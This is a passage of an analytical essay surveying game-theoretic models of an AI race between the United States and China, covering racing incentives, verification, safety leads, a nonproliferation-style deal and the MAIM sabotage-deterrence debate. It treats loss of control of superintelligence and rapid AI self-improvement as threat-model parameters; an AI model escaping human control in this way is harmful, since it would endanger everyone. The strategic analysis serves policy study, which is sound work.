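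The threat is useless against a country that cheats and reaches AGI in the same round, because the game ends before anyone can punish it. In practice, a round lasts as long as a rival takes to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each month, grim trigger works for countries that notice and respond within a month. For countries that take a year, the chance that AGI arrives within that time is 72 per cent, and the threat fails.

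### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

The RAND model does not specify the size of c. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing should think c is very large. The title refers to calls for an AI version of the Manhattan Project.

That case assumes that the first state to develop superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman adopt both assumptions for the sake of argument.

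A race could therefore start a war. A system that could disable a nuclear deterrent would threaten other countries before it was finished, and a government that expected one might attack the data centres or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the racing country might avoid being attacked. Its rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win. The racing country might keep its project secret, but a project that size would show up in energy use, supply chains and the activity of researchers. Or the rival might hold off because it expects to win, but it would expect that only if it were close behind, and then the racing country would not have the spare time for safety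 that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on.

The conditions for a decisive military advantage also make loss of control more likely and more harmful. If superintelligence improved slowly, other countries would keep up or intervene, so that advantage requires a very fast jump in capability. A fast jump leaves little time to adapt the methods of control, and a country that lost control of a system stronger than any army might not survive.

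Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country as well as its enemies. Katzke and Futerman direct this point at Americans who want to win for the sake of democracy. It may also concern leaders in Beijing, since the Communist Party would not want a project whose managers could overthrow it.

I think — no government needs to accept both assumptions in order to race.

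Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to people who want to race because they expect the winner to take everything. A country that wants only a general technological lead can speed up its AI industry without expecting to disarm China, and Katzke and Futerman describe this more limited aim as the dominant view in American politics in 2024.

The dangers do not stop a race on their own either. In one of their examples, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if an agreement brought the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent. If the chance of losing control were 30 per cent, it would hold back without any agreement.

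Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could make cooperation possible even if it is far from perfect. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. Their table also gives 2 to a side that cooperates alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make cooperation the better choice even if the other side races. Swapping those two figures produces the assurance game they describe, in which a side needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will cooperate for cooperation to be the better choice.

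That low figure depends on the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff were −20 instead of 0, a side would need to be 72 per cent sure. Anyone who believes AI could give one side a decisive military advantage has reason to set the payoff very low. The lower requirement makes sense only if racing together is almost as bad as being dominated, which Katzke and Futerman believe it is.

Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic about inspections. Arms control often fails because inspections that prove compliance also reveal military secrets. They expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because developing it would require huge data centres that are visible from outside, and no economy yet depends on it. They accept that cheaper or more dispersed training would weaken this argument, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. War on the Rocks' *Proving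 the Negative* is more sceptical, even about limits on the largest training runs, because each extra measure of assurance may expose something valuable.

### How likely catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the blog post that answers Hunter Ash, puts the argument in terms of probability. If neither side builds superintelligence, each gets 0. If one side wins with a safe system, it gains W and the other loses W. Whichever side wins, there is a probability q that it loses control of its system, in which case each side loses D.

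A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than joint restraint when q is above W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the race is an assurance game. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, roughly the figure Ash had in mind. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. One reader of the post replied that leaders might value winning more than this suggests, because they hope AI will save them from dying of old age.

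The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing is, so the post is right that Ash's fear of a secret rival cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing is, the more each side needs to trust the other before holding back. If W is 10, D is 90, q is 20 per cent and the loser's loss is 10 (illustrative figures again), a side should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If the loss is 30, the side has to be 62 per cent sure. If the loss is 10 but q is only 11 per cent, just over the threshold, the side has to be 90 per cent sure, so an agreement is possible but a small doubt would end it.

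### What each side has to believe

By late 2026 the argument had reached policy debates. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), proposes constraints that states could verify, report and audit. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

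These arguments rest on strong assumptions about what governments believe. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks and benefits. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments understand the danger, and suggest that if each also knew the other was rational, that might almost be enough to create trust. The blog post assumes that both sides make the same estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and treats assurance as the hard part. Martin and Kelly's claim is about mutual restraint, so it gives a government a reason to hold back only if it expects the other to do the same.

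The American and Chinese governments do not appear to see the same risks. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese leaders worry less about AI as a threat to humanity than about political and social unrest, and that they think rapid AI self-improvement is still a long way off. In the RAND model, if one country puts c at 20 and the other puts it at 10, the less worried country accelerates whatever its rival does. The more worried one, if it knows this, accelerates too. One sceptical government is therefore enough to start a race between two countries, although Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats more seriously.

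The countries may not be evenly matched either. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose China would have a 20 per cent chance of being first under a deal to slow down, and a 35 per cent chance in an open race. With A, B and c at 100, 20 and 10, the deal is worth 36 to China and the race is worth 38. China would then prefer the race, even if it trusted the United States completely.

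Companies have another reason to discount the danger. *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, argues that accelerating is the best strategy for AI companies no matter how strongly their executives believe in the risks, partly because the harm falls on other people. In the RAND model, this means a company counts only its own share of c. Two governments might therefore be in an assurance game while the companies they regulate are in a prisoner's dilemma.

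Even if both governments see the danger, they can still end up racing, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium in an assurance game. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained, and proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes to provide that confidence. The two governments have built nothing like this. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither comes with verification or enforcement.

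Some of the strongest opponents of an agreement seem to accept that the problem is mistrust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Matthew Kroenig argued in Foreign Policy that Washington should push ahead until Beijing can be trusted, as Homeland Security Newswire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump's Axis of Ignorance* summarises it. Kroenig's advice fits an assurance game in which one side doubts the other, because in a prisoner's dilemma it would make no difference whether Beijing could be trusted. If Beijing follows the same advice about Washington, both will race.

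## The view that a clear leader can afford to stop

Mutual restraint requires each side to trust the other, but a side that is well ahead may not need that trust. It could slow down alone, use the time to make its system safer, and still deploy first. Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and use part of it for safety work assumes that a leader can do this.

How long the leader can pause without losing its lead depends on how fast its rival could go if it rushed. Suppose the leader could deploy in 6 months, while its rival would need 15 months at a careful pace and 10 if it skipped most of its tests. The leader appears to be 9 months ahead, but it can delay by only 4 months before a rival that rushes might overtake it. Slowing down also gives the rival a better reason to rush.

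In some 1980s models of patent races, a firm drops out as soon as it falls slightly behind, so the leader can take its time. Models of AI races are less reassuring, because in most of them the side that is behind can make up ground by neglecting safety.

### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that takes fewer precautions is therefore more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster for everyone if it does.

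A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with haste. When µ is large, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

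Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is greater than e.

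When enmity is at its maximum of 1, a leader with a lead of 0.2 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent risk of disaster. A lead of 0.6 reduces the risk to 40 per cent, and a lead of 1 removes it. In each case the leader gives up its whole lead for safety and ends up level with a rival that takes no precautions. When enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.4, because the rival could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and the rival would rather lose to the safer system.

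This is the strongest argument for wanting a clear leader. Two teams that know they are exactly tied take no precautions, and every increase in the lead makes the outcome safer until the risk is gone.

The same model gives a reason to be cautious about information. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
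|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability may well win without cutting precautions, in which case cutting them only adds danger. A team that learns it is weak has less to lose, because it probably won't win without taking more risk. If two teams learn that they are almost level, a small cut in safety by either could decide the race, so both keep cutting.

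When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own. With two teams and both e and µ at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if everyone's capability is public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. The risk is lowest, at 50 per cent, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, doubt that this warning about information applies to AI yet. In the older model, the teams know exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and doing slightly more is certain to win the whole prize. Nobody yet knows what a decisive AI system would require, so a developer that learns its rival is two months behind still doesn't know which precautions it could drop and stay ahead.

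### When a lead makes the race more dangerous

In the 2013 model, a longer lead makes the race safer partly because the laggard can see that overtaking isn't worth trying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard with a real chance of winning may behave more recklessly than one that has caught up.

In the model, two states gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy safely and be certain of winning, so each state has reason to wait if it thinks it will get there first.

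A simplified example with illustrative figures shows when a laggard would be tempted to deploy. Let winning be worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, and suppose the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys its best system now, it has a 30 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 60 per cent chance of failing harmlessly and losing later. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 2 per cent and the chance of disaster were still 10 per cent, it would deploy only if e were above 0.83.

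A laggard is most dangerous when it is both hostile and capable. If it catches up, the danger to everyone may fall, because it then understands the technology better and can deploy an equally powerful version at less risk. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating, but one who is slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting a corner.

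The leader may respond by hurrying too. If it expects the laggard to gamble, it can prevent the gamble by winning first, even with a system it would rather have tested for longer. In that case the leader uses its head start to deploy earlier instead of making its system safer.

Safety research can also backfire in this model. In one example with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if it has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Between about 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader waits as well. A discovery that cut the danger from 21 to 16 per cent would lead both to deploy systems they had been holding back, making the race more likely to end in disaster. A big enough improvement would still reduce the overall risk. A leader that uses its lead for safety research and publishes the results too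 early could make its rival more willing to deploy.

Two opposite remedies follow from the model. Other countries could help a frustrated laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Stafford and colleagues are wary of recommending either, and think it may be better to reduce the hostility between the rivals. In their model, more hostility never makes the race safer, whereas a larger gap can raise or lower the risk.

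### Rewarding the laggard for holding back

The leader could also give the laggard a reason to stay behind, as Stafford and Trager propose. They based the idea on the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps to share that technology.

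In the model, each discovery in ordinary AI brings immediate benefits and has some chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that decides the contest. Research by either side can also cause accidents that hurt both. Under the deal, the leader continues its research and the laggard does none. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes for good.

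The laggard gets useful technology for free, after the leader has found out whether it works safely. The leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first, and neither side suffers the accidents that the laggard's own research would have caused.

In the paper's main example, this works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader has so little to fear that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

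The gap needed to prevent a race depends on what ordinary AI is worth. If it is worth little, any sufficiently large gap prevents a race, because a laggard with almost no hope of winning doesn't find research worthwhile. If it is worth a great deal, no gap prevents a race, because the leader would always keep its discoveries. The Goldilocks effect appears only when the value of ordinary AI is between these extremes and the stakes of the final breakthrough are high. When the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, no gap prevents a race, because the leader no longer fears one enough to give up anything to avoid it.

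Sharing knowledge would sometimes persuade the laggard better than money. If the leader paid the laggard to do no research, the gap would widen every year until the leader had no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. In other cases in the model, only money works.

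The nuclear example fits this quite well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade objected to a treaty that gave them nothing in return. The superpowers then added the promises about civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although President Kennedy had expected the number to rise quickly.

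However, studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, although joining the treaty made them less likely to start a weapons programme. An AI leader would have at least as much trouble finding something safe to share, because the methods that improve a commercial model may also bring the laggard closer to superintelligence.

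Under this deal the leader can keep going, but the laggard must accept second place, which Salib thinks China will refuse to do. A government that did not trust the winner to treat it well afterwards might reject the deal even if it offered a higher expected payoff than racing.

### Four thresholds and four worlds

Roussel and colleagues calculate separately when a leader and a laggard would pause. Two states each choose to race or pause. A state that reaches superintelligence first has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it is racing and no chance if it is pausing. The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, so C = 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good.

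A pause in this model is a policy of maximum safety, and one of the two states still wins even if both pause. The choice is therefore between a careful race and a reckless one, much as in the RAND model. A permanent ban would be a greater sacrifice for the leader, which would have to give up a prize it expected to win.

If Δ is the leader's advantage in capability, the leader's chance of winning when both states race or both pause is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). The smaller σ is, the more a given lead raises that chance. Racing while the rival pauses is equivalent to having 0.15 more capability. A lead of 0.2 is therefore just enough for a leader that pauses to remain the favourite against a laggard that races.

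Each state has two thresholds for C, so there are four in all. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and B = (1 − s)/σ. A state pauses in response to a pause if:

C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1

It pauses even against a rival that is racing if:

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1

The table gives the results for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

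| The state pauses if C is at least | Either state, when level | Leader, 0.2 ahead | Laggard, 0.2 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When its rival pauses | 1.59 | 0 (always pauses) | 3.56 |
| When its rival races | 8.86 | 1.35 | 16.38 |

The two states' chances of winning explain why their thresholds are so far apart. If both pause, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. Racing alone would raise that to 97 per cent but bring a 15 per cent risk of losing control, so the leader has no reason to race against a rival that has paused. The laggard wins only 12 per cent of the time if both pause, and 38 per cent if it races alone. That threefold increase is worth the risk unless C is above 3.56.

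Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four "worlds". Two states level with each other are in Preemption when C is below 1.59, and both race. When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, they are in Trust, an assurance game. When C is above 8.86, they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

With a lead of 0.2, both states still race when C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56 they are in Subversion, where the lead allows the leader to pause, but the laggard keeps racing and so prevents a joint pause. Above 3.56 the leader pauses regardless, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too.

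Whether a lead helps therefore depends on how bad both states think a catastrophe would be (C). If C is 2, two evenly matched states could agree to pause if they trusted each other, but a state that was 0.2 behind would refuse. If C is 5, evenly matched states would still need trust to pause, but if one state led by 0.2, both would pause without it.

Even a pause that the laggard ignores makes a catastrophe less likely. The chance is 15 per cent when both race but less than 6 per cent when only the laggard does, because the careful leader still wins 62 per cent of the time. With a lead of 0.4, a laggard racing alone would win less than 8 per cent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 per cent. At that lead the laggard would still race if C were below 4.09, so a long lead can reduce the risk even without persuading the laggard to stop.

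The laggard's threshold of 3.56 depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 1.57 if σ is 0.2, which makes the outcome less predictable, and to 2.19 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize. It rises to 5.93 if the laggard thinks that racing carries only a 5 per cent risk of losing control, even after allowing for the smaller boost from such a race.

These numbers are small compared with what many people think is at stake. A government that thought losing control was ten times as bad as winning was good would be well above 3.56. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving in this direction, and cite surveys, statements by researchers and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. But much of their evidence comes from the United States and its allies, which are ahead. In their model, a joint pause depends more on what the laggard believes, and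 Chan's account of Chinese leaders suggests that they worry more about unrest than about losing control of AI.

### Whether the laggard could stop first

One writer on an internet forum proposed reversing the plan so that the laggard pauses first. The laggard has nothing to lose by stopping if it has no chance of catching up, would gain nothing by coming second, and would rather live under the leader than see an AI take over. The leader, no longer under pressure, might then slow down too, as long as it could tell whether the laggard had started again and could stay ahead if it had.

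The equations of Roussel and colleagues partly support this idea. With a lead of 0.2 and C at 1, both states race and the laggard expects a payoff of −0.05. If the laggard could visibly bind itself to a pause, the leader's best reply would be to pause too, and the laggard would then expect 0.12. But once the leader had paused, the laggard could raise its payoff to 0.26 by racing again. This is a commitment problem, since a leader that expected the laggard to resume racing would not pause.

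In May 2026 the proposal's author largely withdrew it. The author now thought that AI might advance too abruptly for such a sequence of pauses to work, and that a short pause was probably far from enough to solve alignment.

### How long leads are now

Analysts of real AI systems measure a lead in months, which none of these models does. They usually compare the best closed models, which are American, with the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese and whose parameters anyone can download. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most of the major open models that Raschka has tracked since 2024 were two to six months behind when they came out.

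The gap has not changed much in a year. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that Mozilla estimated the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found that open models were improving faster on this measure.

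Leads seem to be longer in cybersecurity, one of the areas where a narrow system might start a preemption race. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open model, China's GLM-5.3, was as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag of an earlier version, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for previous open models. CAISI, an American government body that evaluates AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

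The true lead could be longer or shorter than these figures, because comparisons of released models leave out whatever either side hasn't released. Benchmarks also measure how far behind a rival is at its present pace, but a leader considering a pause needs to know how quickly that rival could catch up if it dropped its precautions. However, followers can learn from what the leader releases, so they might slow down if the leader stopped releasing new models.

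If the lead is three to seven months, using it for safety research may not reduce the risk much. In the earlier example based on Tan's model, eight years of research give a 0.8 chance of an aligned system. Three more months would raise that chance to 0.81, and seven would raise it to 0.82. If AI systems did most of the safety research, they might achieve far more in that time, but similar systems could also help the laggard catch up.

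## The view that the threat of sabotage will hold rivals back

A leader that slows down has to worry about being overtaken. If its lead is large enough to frighten its rivals, it also has to worry about a preventive attack, meant to stop it from becoming stronger later. Rivals have an obvious reason to attack a country that is close to a decisive capability. If that country expects an attack, it may be better off if everyone waits than if it dashes for the capability.

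Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a strategy on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

### Who threatens what

The United States and China are the main players, and each threatens to disable any project the other uses to seek sole control of superintelligence. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an escalation ladder, and its early steps give the country seeking control a chance to back down.

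The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers. Their reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguishes this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They think a recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become an overwhelming one, and also a likely way to lose control of AI.

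A recursion threatens rivals whether or not the leader keeps control of its system. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to attack before the project is finished, and they expect a leader that foresees this not to start it.

Fear of catastrophe therefore gives a side a reason to attack, which it did not do in Tan's model. A side that can stop its rival's deployment avoids all of the expected harm, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to attack.

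Hendrycks and colleagues think this danger exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. They want governments to make it more predictable by discussing what would provoke an attack and by not protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival panics. They reject both a moratorium and an American project to win a monopoly. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop cheating. Sabotage would be a crude way to do this during the years it took to build a verification system.

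### When an attack is worth making

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a successful dash is worth 100 to the side that makes it and 0 to the other, and that each side gets 50 if both hold back. An attack has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the dash, which would put the two sides level again. Attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by 10, counting retaliation and the risk of war, and a successful attack lowers the other side's payoff by 20.

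A laggard that does nothing gets 0, while one that attacks expects 0.8 × 50 − 10 = 30, so the threat is believable. The leader expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (50 − 20) = 44 from dashing, and would do better to wait for 50. The possibility of sabotage lowers the expected payoff of going first from 100 to 44 and raises that of coming second from 0 to 30.

| Kind of attack | Going first | Coming second | Everyone waiting |
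|---|---|---|---|
| No attack possible | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Stops the dash 80% of the time | 44 | 30 | 50 |
| Stops it only 30% of the time | 79 | 5 | 50 |
| Stops it 80% of the time and does 40 of damage | 28 | 30 | 50 |
| Stops it 80% of the time but costs the attacker 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

With the most damaging attack, going first is worth less than coming second and less than everyone waiting. In the last row, the laggard would have to spend 60 to gain 40, so it doesn't attack. The leader knows this and dashes as if there were no threat.

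The laggard should attack if the harm it would suffer as a result is less than the loss it expects to avoid. That loss depends on what its leaders believe about the winner's power. It would be smaller if nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with AGI, as the political scientist James Fearon argues, or if the laggard expected to copy the leader's system soon after it was built. Karl Mueller of RAND raises this second possibility in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if it expected to be better at using the technology, and an attack would then be counterproductive.

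How much an attacker stands to lose depends mostly on retaliation. An air raid on American data centres could not be anonymous and might start a major war, whereas a government might hope to deny a small act of sabotage. But Mueller points out that attacks small enough to conceal may achieve less. In the example, a secret attack that loses the laggard 5 and works 20 per cent of the time is worth making, since it gains the laggard 10, but it would do very little to discourage the leader.

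### Why stopping the project may not be enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a country loses much the same thing whether it halts its project or has it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead despite the threat.

In the example, if an attack works 80 per cent of the time and only puts the sides level, the leader expects 60 from dashing and 50 from waiting. Dashing becomes the worse choice only if a successful attack also does more than 12.5 of damage. If an attack works 30 per cent of the time, that extra damage must be more than 116, which exceeds the whole prize.

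David Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that it will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm that even success would not be worth it. Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, so the threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Such attacks are much more likely than sabotage to lead to war. The threatened attack must therefore be harmful enough to deter a rival but not so harmful that carrying it out would be reckless, and there may be no such attack.

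Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race. The country would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. They also believe that the threat prevents a dash, which is a stronger claim.

### Knowing when the moment has come

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a critique by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because a nuclear attack crosses a clear red line and is hard to mistake for anything else. AI has no equivalent. Automation of AI research increases gradually, and a country could advance through what strategists call salami slicing, taking many small steps without any one of them seeming to justify an attack.

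Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and rivals seem reluctant to test the limit. Early, limited sabotage could also show a country that it had gone too far.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. A government can stay well away from the line by leaving the American power grid alone, but it cannot avoid automated AI research as easily, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Abecassis adds that even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do, and that users can extend a model's abilities after training.

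A foreign government knows even less. In the example, an attack loses the laggard 10 and would gain it 40 if the dash is real, so it is worth making if the laggard puts the chance of a real dash above 25 per cent. A laggard that attacked at just over 25 per cent would be wrong almost three times out of four. If it valued being dominated at −200 instead of 0, it would attack at just over 5 per cent. A government that fears defeat more needs less evidence to attack, which is the worry behind Rehman and colleagues' warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

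Better information would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that countries could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses a certain line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether it has. Abecassis would set the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. This would delay some of AI's benefits, and the policy would begin to look like the moratorium that Hendrycks and colleagues reject.

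### Too many targets, and the risk of war

Michael Mazarr, who wrote the RAND critique with Iskander Rehman and Mueller, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are much more exposed to sabotage. The most advanced systems need enormous data centres that are hard to put underground, AI companies' security is lax, and the supply of the best chips depends on a few vulnerable links. Protecting all this would take time that a country in a close race could not spare.

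Both could be right, because destroying a country's AI industry is much harder than delaying its leading project. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts a sabotage campaign as effective if it delays the other side by at least six months. Six months is close to the longest lead that analysts measured between American and Chinese models in 2026, so the trailing country might need only a delay.

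The leader could restore its lead by sabotaging the laggard in return. Abecassis has repeatedly seen this in war games about superintelligence, where the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other in secret and both carry on more slowly. In none of the games Abecassis has seen did espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stop AI development. A few games can't settle what governments would do, but they give some reason to doubt that the threat of sabotage would make both sides stop.

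Critics also worry that a limited attack would lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute most of that risk to the race itself. They argue that a country that believed its rival was about to gain total power might attack with or without a theory of deterrence, and that agreed warnings would at least leave time to negotiate. This is a fair answer to anyone who assumes there would be peace without MAIM, but it is less convincing if the policy encourages governments to prepare for attacks they would not otherwise have considered.

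Delaney puts rough odds on the whole argument, taking China as the country that attacks:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to cause the six-month delay.
- If that happens, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

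Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that the mechanism works. Delaney's definition of success includes an actual attack, so this is not the chance that the threat alone keeps the peace. The estimates also imply about a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how much danger can remain even if the theory is broadly right.

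Russia fits the theory less well. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage a leading project, because it has little hope of competing in AI. For the same reason, it would have less to lose if the leader sabotaged Russian projects in return or if both sides agreed to slow down.

### The incentive to dash before the strike

Mazarr's most damaging objection is that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival could act might then be able to block the rival's attack. The threat of attack would therefore give a country a reason to go faster and hide its work, which is the breakout that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

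In the example, suppose half the attacks that would have worked now come too late, so the chance of stopping a dash falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The damage needed to deter the leader then rises from 12.5 to 75. The laggard also has a reason to attack at the first sign of danger, when its information is worst.

How serious this is depends on how long a recursion would take. Abecassis cites the possibility that it would be over in days or weeks, too soon for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months or years. Years would give a rival plenty of time. A few months might be enough for an attack already prepared, but not for escalating gradually with negotiations between steps.

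This objection also shows how much MAIM differs from the nuclear doctrine it is named after. Mazarr says that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate, and that MAIM inverts this logic by making the first strike the source of stability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their theory is about preemption rather than retaliation, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They see this as an advantage, because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody finds out who was responsible. But a side that relies on striking first cannot safely wait to see what its rival does.

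### Root's sequence of games

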